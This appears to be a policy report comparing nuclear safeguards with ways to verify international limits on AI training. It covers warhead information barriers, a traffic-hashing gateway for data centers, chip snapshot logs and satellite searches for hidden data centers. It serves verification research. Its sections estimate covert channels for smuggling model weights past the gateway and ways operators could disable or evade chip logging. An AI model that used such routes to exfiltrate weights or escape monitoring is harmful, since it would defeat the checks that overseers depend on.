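A company is unlikely to show its programs and training data to inspectors who may report to a rival government. Nuclear inspectors have worked close to comparable secrets, including centrifuge designs and warheads, for decades. In most of those cases, the fact they had to check was much simpler than the secret, so the host could show them the fact without revealing the secret. In computing, the best evidence that an operator has kept the rules is the work itself, which includes the programs and data that companies want to protect.

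### Counting warheads under a cover

The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. Inspectors could pick a missile and check how many warheads it carried. The host could put a soft cover over each reentry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. The inspectors examined the covers beforehand and then counted the covered shapes, so they learned the number of warheads but very little about the design.

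A badly fitting cover could hide an additional warhead, so the covers needed rules too. According to a text on a US government website, the United States understood that Russia would add measurements of the covers on its SS-25 missiles, along with seals, for inspections under the earlier START I treaty. The text gives the cover's dimensions, including a length of 229 cm.

Centrifuges are sensitive because a state that copies the design could enrich uranium itself. Walker (2017) recounts in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that a standard approach to inspecting centrifuge plants was delayed for more than a decade by disputes, particularly over inspectors' access to sensitive areas. In the early 1980s the states settled on limited access. *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists infrequent, unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls among the checks for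 secret production of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect dust, which can show how far a plant has enriched its uranium but not how its centrifuges work.

The Additional Protocol has a general procedure for sensitive places, called managed access. The British version, *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), lets the state ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets or information useful for making weapons. The state can name the sensitive places in advance. But the arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to resolve a question about the state's declaration.

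This works because monitors can learn a number, a mass or an enrichment level without learning a design. For example, knowing that a pipe carries uranium enriched to 5 percent does not help anyone build a centrifuge.

### Checking that a warhead is real

Checking compliance without learning secrets is much harder if a treaty requires states to dismantle warheads. Inspectors would then need to know that each object is a real warhead and not a dummy, and the measurements that could show this would also reveal the warhead's design.

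One solution is an information barrier. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes it as a layer of electronics or software that keeps the raw measurements from the inspector and shows only "pass" or "fail". The test might check whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Even the choice of test can reveal something about real warheads, because its threshold is chosen to suit them.

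Inspectors can avoid setting such thresholds by comparing each object with a reference warhead. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) suggest taking the reference from a randomly chosen deployed weapon, so that the host cannot prepare a fake. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) described an earlier experiment that used neutrons to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

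States have been slow to rely on any of these methods. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. Partly for this reason, past treaties between Washington and Moscow focused on destroying missiles and bombers instead.

### What a chip's power draw gives away

Inspectors can count chips without learning secrets, much as they can count covered warheads, because a serial number doesn't show what program a chip runs. Checking the program is more like authenticating a warhead. The most direct method is to rerun it, but the verifier's computers then need the model's weights, the training software and the data, which may include users' private messages.

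A leak from AI monitoring could also do more damage than one from nuclear monitoring. Someone who learns a warhead's design still has to obtain plutonium and build the weapon, while someone who copies a model's weights already has the model.

Sensors outside the chip do not require the operator to hand over anything, but their recordings can contain secrets too. The electrical signals that distinguish training from inference also vary with the model's structure and the data it processes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies, two of them from 2026, that used physical traces to recover neural networks' structure or weights. They also cite work from 2025 and 2026 that reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of models made up of many specialized parts, called experts. These models send each piece of text to only a few experts, so the choice of experts carries information about the text.

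A more detailed recording is therefore better evidence for the verifier but a bigger risk for the operator. If the verifier's question is simple, most of the detail can be thrown away. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 50 million readings in each five-second recording, but their classifier used only 30 numbers calculated from them, and it worked almost as well with far fewer readings. A monitor could act as an information barrier for chips by filtering out the faster signals before recording anything and sending only the answer to the verifier.

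Researchers would still need to test what the slower signal reveals. At the least, the answers would show when a company trains models and for how long, which its competitors might want to know. To determine whether the training is forbidden, the verifier would still need evidence about the program, which again raises the problem of checking the work without learning secrets.

### Whose instrument is it?

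An information barrier also needs hardware that both sides trust. The host worries that a device built by the verifier will record or transmit the host's secrets, while the verifier worries that a device built by the host will always show "pass".

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* dealt with this problem for neutron detectors, which the host could use to show that an object on a missile or bomber was not nuclear. If both sides agreed, the host could supply the detectors under these rules:

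- The host gave the other side one detector of each model to buy or examine, with documents explaining how it worked.
- It brought one to three sets to each point where inspectors entered the country.
- The other side could partly take the sets apart, test them with a neutron source and seal the cases.
- On later visits, inspectors checked the seals, chose which set to use and had up to four hours to test it.

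The rules let inspectors choose which set to use but don't require them to choose at random. A random choice would be harder to exploit, because a host that had rigged one of three sets would have only a one-in-three chance of having it used. Digital signatures, which the IAEA uses on its unattended instruments, protect a reading from later changes but cannot show that the instrument took it correctly.

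A modern digital device is much harder to inspect this way. Kowitt and colleagues point out that its chips may contain millions of parts about 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. They therefore built an information barrier from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each roughly a centimeter across, which inspectors could X-ray or cut open.

The device sends a pulse of neutrons through an object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons reach the detector later. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows and discards the rest before anyone can record them. Only 15 of the device's parts carry the raw signal. A uranium foil in the beam, of undisclosed thickness, also changes the counts, so inspectors can compare two objects without working out what either contains.

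In a test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, plates of highly enriched uranium gave matching counts, while depleted uranium, used to represent a fake warhead, did not. The researchers have not yet worked out how the two sides would certify the parts, or how to check the rest of the equipment, such as the detector and its cables.

A data center's traffic is too much for 500 parts of this kind to process. Cankaya and colleagues propose using fast digital processors that only one side trusts and giving the other side a way to check their output.

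### Fingerprints of a data center's traffic

Their design is a gateway on the data center's connection to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The operator routes all outside traffic through the gateway, which sits just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming data.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message. For example, a computer opening a connection can choose among about 28,000 port numbers, enough to hide about 15 bits of information. The gateway substitutes a random number. Both sides contribute to that number, so neither can control it.
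3. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. A processor trusted by the verifier calculates a hash of each group of packets. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can run the calculation backward to recover the data.
5. Only the hashes go to the verifier, through a separate optical fiber. A passive splitter, which divides the light and runs no software, gives the operator a copy of the signal. The operator can therefore confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides record when each hash arrives.
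6. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which runs the work again. If the result has the same hash, the declared work matches the traffic.

The operator cannot rewrite its records later, because the verifier already holds their hashes. The verifier also does not have to check every record. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

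Storage should be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 chips would have to keep at most about 1.26 million terabytes of data a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center.

Hashes can leak secrets if they cover too little text. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token and the rest of the packet was predictable, the verifier could calculate the hash of every possible token and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could guess sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or using one hash for many packets.

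### What could still get out

A successful check shows that declared work produced the traffic that left the building. The gateway does not directly detect hidden work inside, and a secret training run could continue for weeks without sending anything out. The gateway would become useful when someone tried to remove the finished model or sell access to it.

If the verifier reran enough declared work, it might also conclude that the chips had no time left for anything else. It would need a good estimate of how much work the chips could have done, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to other instruments.

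Some hidden messages would still get through the gateway. The table uses their estimates to show how long an operator would need to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. The last two rows assume a site with 200,000 chips.

| Route | Capacity | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 100-gigabit link with no gateway | 100 billion bits a second | 80 seconds |
| The number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits a second | About 130 years |
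| Small variations in the model's answers | About 40 million bits a second | 2.3 days |
| Interrupted answers, blamed on faulty hardware | About 1,250 bits a day | About 18 million years |

The second row leaves out the order of packets from different connections, which could carry far more information unless the gateway fixed that too.

The model's answers are the biggest weakness. Rounding differences between chips can slightly change a model's output, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches when it reruns the work. An operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. The figure of 2.3 days is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the operator controls all the answers. Developers can remove most of the mismatches with software that gives the same result every time, and DeepSeek released such software in 2026. But the operator would also have to log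 how it grouped requests and which software versions it used, so the secure facility would hold more information about the operator's methods.

Even the slowest route could matter if the message is short. It carries about 1,250 bits a day, enough for roughly 150 characters of text, which might be all a hidden program has to send.

The gateway also does not stop people from carrying data out on a hard drive or sending it by concealed radio or over the power lines. It does not limit hidden messages going into the site or determine whether the declared work was permitted. Someone at the secure facility, or a program that both sides accept, would have to examine the work itself. The facility would hold all the secrets that the gateway keeps from the verifier, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the facility's design to other research.

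So far, Cankaya and colleagues report only a Python simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second, roughly 1/2,500 the speed of a single 100-gigabit link. Most of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses similar network taps to time-stamp trades, and researchers have built devices that clean packets at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

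### Have states managed this before?

Baker argued in 2023 that preparation could reduce secrecy concerns about AI monitoring to a level that states had handled before. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their civilian nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. States also accepted inspectors near centrifuges and missiles, with precautions such as escorts, checks on the inspectors' equipment and cameras that did not transmit live. Baker quotes a 1998 history of the IAEA that found no substantiated case since 1970 of the agency disclosing confidential safeguards information.

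These precedents are convincing for seals, cameras and chip counts, which require inspectors to be near the machines but not to examine the programs running on them. For checks on the programs themselves, Baker's argument depends on someone first developing a secure method that protects privacy. The closest nuclear precedent is warhead authentication, which states have studied for decades but not put into practice. The IAEA's good record is also less reassuring for digital secrets, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may never learn of the theft.

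Computing work is easier to check than a warhead in one respect, because two copies of a file have the same hash, while two warheads of the same design differ slightly and every measurement has some error. Training methods also become outdated much faster than warhead designs, so a company might accept checks on year-old work that it would refuse on current work. But with that delay, the verifier would lose most of its warning time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month, so a check a year later could only confirm that someone had already broken the treaty.

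Baker's condition is therefore still unmet, but engineers could test the gateway without risking any secrets. They could install one at a site that runs an openly published model on made-up requests, and invite specialists from the other side to try to smuggle data past it. IAEA safeguards also started small, with research reactors, before states accepted them at all their declared civilian plants.

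## Can a gap in monitoring be repaired afterwards?

Monitoring sometimes lapses because cameras break or a state orders inspectors to leave. At a plutonium store, inspectors can usually make up for the gap by measuring the material again. At a data center, they can recount the chips, but the chips will look the same whatever they ran during the gap.

### How soon the agency wants to know

The IAEA's timeliness goals set how quickly it should detect the sudden removal of one significant quantity. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* bases them roughly on conversion times:

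| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Material that needs further enrichment or irradiation, such as low enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

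The intervals between inspections only loosely match the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. A state could shape stolen plutonium metal into parts well before a monthly check, though it would still have to assemble the weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency may allow longer intervals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The yearly material balance, rather than the timing of these checks, is meant to catch slow theft.

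### Measuring the vault again

Suppose the camera at the plutonium vault fails for ten days and a worker breaks the seal. Inspectors recount the cans and measure a random sample. Any plutonium taken during the gap would still be missing, so if the stock matches the records, the inspectors attach a new seal and start a new record.

A recount covers only the declared material. If the cameras fail at a reactor, the operator could irradiate undeclared uranium and remove the plutonium before the cameras come back on, and a recount would still find all the declared fuel. So even in nuclear safeguards, a monitoring gap is harder to repair at a plant that can make new material than at a storage site.

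### Three days of computing

After a ten-day gap in monitoring at a data center, inspectors could use serial numbers to confirm that all 100,000 chips were in their racks. That would re-establish the inventory, but it would not show what the chips had run during the gap. A training run does not change a chip's weight or appearance, and the next program overwrites the chip's working memory.

At the speed assumed when counting chips, 100,000 H100s reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about three days. Ten such runs could finish between monthly inspections. The table shows how long a gap in monitoring would have to last to fit one complete run.

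| Chips at the site | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

A monthly check would therefore be enough for some combinations of site and threshold. At any site with many thousands of chips, it would be far too infrequent for the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

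Short gaps also add up, because an operator can save a partly trained model and resume training later. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so an operator with 100,000 chips could complete one in about twelve weeks if monitoring failed for six hours a week. The verifier could keep a running total of unmonitored chip-hours and treat 7 million as a rough significant quantity for gaps.

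A trained model is harder to recover than stolen plutonium. A state that returns 8 kg of plutonium no longer has it, but a model is a file, so a state could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that people could copy the weights of an illegally trained model "undetectably" and run the model on consumer graphics chips.

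A verifier might still detect a model trained during a monitoring gap if the operator later used it in a monitored data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a rule that models in large-scale use need a declared training history, which this model would lack. An operator who used the model only in secret would avoid this check.

### Iran's missing centrifuge records

Nuclear inspectors have faced a gap they could not repair by measuring material. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the equipment Iran used to make rotors and bellows, two important centrifuge parts. Iran ended this access in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed all surveillance and monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal.

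According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made and still had, and "it will not be possible to restore" that continuity. The agency also lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025. It said this loss urgently needed to be addressed but did not call it permanent.

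The IAEA has a recent baseline for Iran's uranium but no reliable total for its centrifuges. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that the agency had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent. If inspectors return, they can measure what is left and compare, although they may struggle to tell theft from losses in the bombing. They could also count the centrifuges in the declared plants, which held more than 20,000 before the attacks. But Iran could have stored others in any warehouse, and measuring the uranium again would not show how many.

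By mid-November 2026, the agency had not begun to repair either gap. Inspectors had been unable to verify the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although the guidelines call for monthly checks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), which describes the agency's November 13 report. Iran said talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat. The agency also did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the attacks began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

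Machinery was thus harder to account for afterwards than nuclear material, even before anyone had to monitor AI chips. Chips are easier to count than centrifuges, because manufacturers' sales records could supply the missing total number. But their past use is harder to establish. A centrifuge that has enriched uranium leaves behind the uranium and traces of dust, while a chip leaves only data, which the operator can erase.

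### Snapshots of a model in training

Computing could have a lasting record if the chips made one as they worked. Shavit's 2023 paper is the origin of the best-known design. Each chip would save occasional snapshots of the model it was training, and the operator would later have to show which training run each snapshot came from. A check would go as follows:

1. At a random moment, on average once every ten days, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly stops the chip. It copies the model weights in the chip's memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only a slice. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
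2. The chip calculates a hash of the slice and stores it where only the firmware can write. The slice itself goes to the operator's own storage, so no secrets leave the site.
3. Months later, an inspector picks the chip at random from the inventory. The inspector confirms its serial number, looks for physical tampering and reads the stored hashes. An operator who does not want inspectors in the building can send the chip to a neutral site.
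4. The operator retrieves the slice, and a secure computer confirms that it matches the hash. The operator also supplies a training transcript, which contains the training data, the settings and versions of the model saved along the way.
5. The secure computer reruns short stretches of the training. It starts from one saved version and checks that the result is close to the next, and that the slice fits the model at that point. Exact agreement is unlikely because of small hardware differences.
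6. The verifier now knows how the operator trained the model and can compare the transcript with the treaty's rules on compute, data or tested abilities.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so step 5 covers only samples. The check also assumes that an operator could not invent a second, innocent-looking transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit considers this plausible, but nobody has proved it. The number of possible slices is enormous, but the verifier would still need tests that reliably expose a fake transcript. Shavit presents designing such tests as an open problem.

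### How many snapshots a hidden run would leave

At Shavit's rate, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would leave about 29,000 snapshots, however the operator divided the work between chips and days. If the run used all 100,000 chips at a site for three days, about a quarter of them would hold a snapshot, and an inspector who examined 11 random chips would have a 96 percent chance of finding one. If the run used only 9,600 of the chips for a month, the inspector would need to examine about 32 for a similar chance.

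Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year worldwide to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of this size within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The pauses could slow down a large site. With 100,000 chips, one would stop about every nine seconds, and in a synchronized training run all the others might have to wait. If each pause lasted a third of a second, the site would lose about 4 percent of its time. The site could take snapshots a tenth as often, and a 10<sup>25</sup> run would still leave about 2,900 snapshots. For the three-day run, the inspector would then have to examine about 104 chips instead of 11.

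The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. It cannot easily distinguish training from unrelated work such as climate modeling, so Shavit would exempt some chips until a better method exists. The guarantee would cover only chips the operator had agreed to have monitored. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

Later proposals would add other kinds of record. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed would keep hashes of all traffic in and out of the site, so some record would survive if the chips' own logs failed. A simpler record would be a running count of the operations a chip performs, like a car's odometer. Ansari reports that the H100 already has such counters. If they were secure, an inspector could read them before and after a camera failure and learn how much computing had taken place, though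 not what it was for. But the counters are meant for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the firmware. Ansari ranks secure metering and cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware mechanisms.

### When the log itself stops

A log helps only if it keeps running while other instruments fail. If the operator disables the logging firmware for three days, inspectors will find no snapshots from that period and can't tell from the log whether the chips were idle or trained a forbidden model.

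The verifier could at least notice that records were missing. If every chip takes snapshots even when idle, a site with 100,000 chips should produce about 300,000 a month, give or take about 550. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with the logs switched off would leave the total about 29,000 short, and even a run of 10<sup>24</sup> would leave it 2,900 short. Both shortfalls are far too large to be due to chance. Chips out for repair would cause smaller shortfalls, which the verifier could check against the repair records. An operator who had altered the firmware could send false idle snapshots instead, so inspectors would still have to examine chips for tampering.

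This count resembles a material balance with very little measurement error, but a shortfall is less informative than missing plutonium. It shows how much chip time went unrecorded, and no later measurement can supply the missing record.

The operator could try to explain the gap, for example with transcripts of permitted work supposedly done during it. Re-running the work could confirm that it gives the stated result, but not that these chips did it in those three days, because the operator might have done it earlier or on other machines.

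### Stopping the chips during an outage

Since the verifier cannot reconstruct the lost period, an agreement could require computing to stop whenever monitoring stops. Nuclear safeguards have no such automatic shutdown. In January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access the agency could not conclude that all declared material remained in peaceful use, but the warning did not shut anything down.

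In one version of Shavit's design, the chip sends each hash to a server that the verifier trusts and cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt. If the connection fails, each chip stops at its next snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days, the chips would stop too slowly to keep an operator from reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An operator who dropped each stopped chip from the training run and continued with the rest would get there in about 3.4 days, compared with 2.9 days without the rule.

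The chips would therefore need permission that expires much sooner. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which small security blocks spread across the chip hold an allowance of computing granted in advance. The chip uses up the allowance as it works and stops when none is left. If states wanted to keep any outage from permitting more than a tenth of a forbidden run, a site with 100,000 H100s could have an allowance of about seven hours under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or about 42 minutes under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Repeated outages would have to draw on the same allowance, or the operator could spread a run across them.

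Until such chips exist, the treaty could require the operator to cut the power when monitoring fails. The seals and power meter described earlier would show whether the chips stayed off. The meter would need its own battery and data link so that it did not fail along with the other instruments.

Unnecessary shutdowns would be expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 100,000 chips cost $3.1 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $70,000 for every idle hour, not including losses to customers who lose service. An attacker could also shut down a site by cutting its link to the verifier. A second link and spare instruments would make both kinds of shutdown less common, and the allowance would give staff time to fix a fault before the chips stopped.

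## Can hidden data centers be found as hidden nuclear plants are?

Seals, sensors and chip logs work only at sites the verifier knows about. A state could violate a treaty by running forbidden work outside its declared data centers. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq, where inspectors spent years checking declared buildings while a weapons program grew next to them. The agency now has better ways to search for secret plants, but one of the best depends on the dust that nuclear material leaves behind. Computing leaves no similar trace, so a verifier would have to look for the buildings or track the chips from the factory onward.

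### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha research center twice a year. According to Thorne (1992), *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, the declared parts, mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection team after the war, said in an interview published by PNNL that earlier inspectors had visited only two or three facilities there, under heavy escort. The Washington Institute quotes him as saying that in 1991 his team found a whole area that safeguards inspectors had never entered, where Iraq had done most of its secret development work.

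Iraq had also built a secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Inspectors noticed that the site had needed far more electricity than making transformers, its declared purpose, would require. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets from enrichment machines. In July 1991, Iraq declared the program, including nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

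The agency's seals and cameras had not failed. As Baker explains, comprehensive safeguards agreements were meant to check known plants, not to find secret ones. The Additional Protocol, written in response, gives the agency more information and, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2021), short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, which would have covered the rest of Tuwaitha. It also makes suspicious places elsewhere in the country much easier to inspect. The agency decides where to look partly from tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share.

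Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, whereas the older one repeatedly missed secret plants. That record is encouraging, but it can't include a plant that nobody has discovered. The IAEA itself is cautious. It reported that 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force by mid-2025. According to a 2026 statement from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), the agency had concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and it was still evaluating another 63.

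### Dust from an enrichment plant

The surface wipes that inspectors use at declared enrichment plants also work in suspicious buildings. Even a well-run enrichment plant leaks a little uranium gas, which reacts with moisture in the air and settles as solid particles. A particle one thousandth of a millimeter across contains about 10 billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium has 0.7 percent, so a particle with 60 percent must have come from enriched material. The laboratory can measure particles one at a time, so it can find a few highly enriched ones among thousands of ordinary ones.

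The particles can remain after the equipment is gone. In 2003, samples from a workshop in Tehran contained highly enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building. Iran then admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium. The agency later found that the evidence tended to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts. Inspectors who find an enriched particle therefore know that someone enriched uranium, but not always where.

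A data center leaves no such dust. It gives off heat, noise and radio waves, but only while it is running. If inspectors reached a building after the operator had removed the chips, they might find empty racks and an unusually large power supply. As at Tarmiya, this would be suspicious, but it would not show what the chips had run.

Other parts of the nuclear approach apply better to data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests inspecting suspected sites and collecting records from companies that supply specialized data center equipment. It also suggests checking the layout of declared data centers for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

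### How small a site can a satellite find?

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are much harder to detect.

The main clue to a hidden data center is its cooling equipment. Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and electrical substations when it identifies AI data centers from above. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling equipment normally found at a much larger building. Among US commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The smaller a data center is, the more its cooling equipment looks like that of an ordinary business.

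The table combines their findings with the amount of computing each site could do in 90 days, again at 40 percent of full speed.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | Can satellites pick it out? | Data centers at least this large | Largest 90-day training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | No estimate | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 335–1,325 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
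| 1,000 | 1 MW | With difficulty | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 10,000–30,000 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

The counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who estimated a 70 percent chance that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. That range is probably too low, because the study missed some companies' private data centers and some Chinese sites. Even so, a verifier could plausibly visit every known site above 10 MW. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, more than twice the upper estimate. Visiting 30,000 sites would take about ten times as many visits as the IAEA made that year.

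Electricity records could narrow the search, since data centers use power steadily day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A verifier would also need the power company's cooperation to see the records, and searching by aircraft would require the state's permission to fly over its territory. Satellites require neither, so they are the most useful starting point.

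Whether satellites can find hidden data centers depends on the treaty's compute threshold. A 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s, and a data center that large would normally be visible from above. A run at the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose needs only about 320 over the same period, far too few for satellites to find.

Better chips will make hidden data centers harder to find, even apart from the falling compute thresholds discussed earlier. A satellite image shows how much heat a building has to get rid of, but not how much computing it does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in computing per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could do about four times as much computing after three years and look much the same from above.

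### One study and four missed sites

The 10 MW figure rests on a single study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found all the data centers above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

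The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state were, a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, but they describe the whole subject as under-investigated. 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month, so satellites alone could not guarantee compliance with even a fairly loose limit.

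Whistleblowers and spies might reveal what satellites miss, as intelligence did in Iraq. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq's program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Far fewer people are needed to run a data center, so fewer could reveal it.

### Chips with an owner but no address

Sales records are another way to search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to unnamed Chinese companies, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

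Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in seven hours. It is also uncertain, because Epoch AI (2026) found in April 2026 that it had overstated the "Other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the estimated remainder.

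Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The data centers Epoch AI has located hold only 15 percent of the chips, or about 3 million. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure to find, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

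A treaty would give the verifier an advantage over these researchers, because owners would have to declare their chips. Baker points out that even a false declaration can help, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed a different purpose. Similarly, a verifier could compare a state's list of chips with the manufacturers' records of sales there.

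### Tracking chips from the factory

Advanced chips are much easier to monitor than uranium because very few companies can make them. Production relies heavily on TSMC, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins processors to their memory.

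By contrast, more than a dozen countries mine uranium. Iraq's unreported uranium came from Brazil, Niger, Portugal and its own phosphate ore, which it was already processing for fertilizer. Comprehensive safeguards agreements do not require states to declare their uranium mines and mills as nuclear facilities.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. He contrasts the one TSMC and one ASML with the nine states that have nuclear weapons. Suppliers and nuclear powers are not really comparable, but the number of uranium sources supports the same conclusion. Brundage also expects that tracking the ten largest data centers would be feasible and tracking the top thousand much harder, which is a good reason to start monitoring at the chip factory.

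Koopmanschap and Barten describe a form of factory tracking in which the verifier would register each AI chip when it is made and follow it through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored data center. States would normally not let chips leave the monitored system. Any factory the verifier could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

If this worked, the verifier would need to search for hidden data centers only once, when the treaty began, because no new chips could reach them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Secret enrichment plants are much more feasible. Iraq built one at Tarmiya and was preparing a duplicate when the war began.

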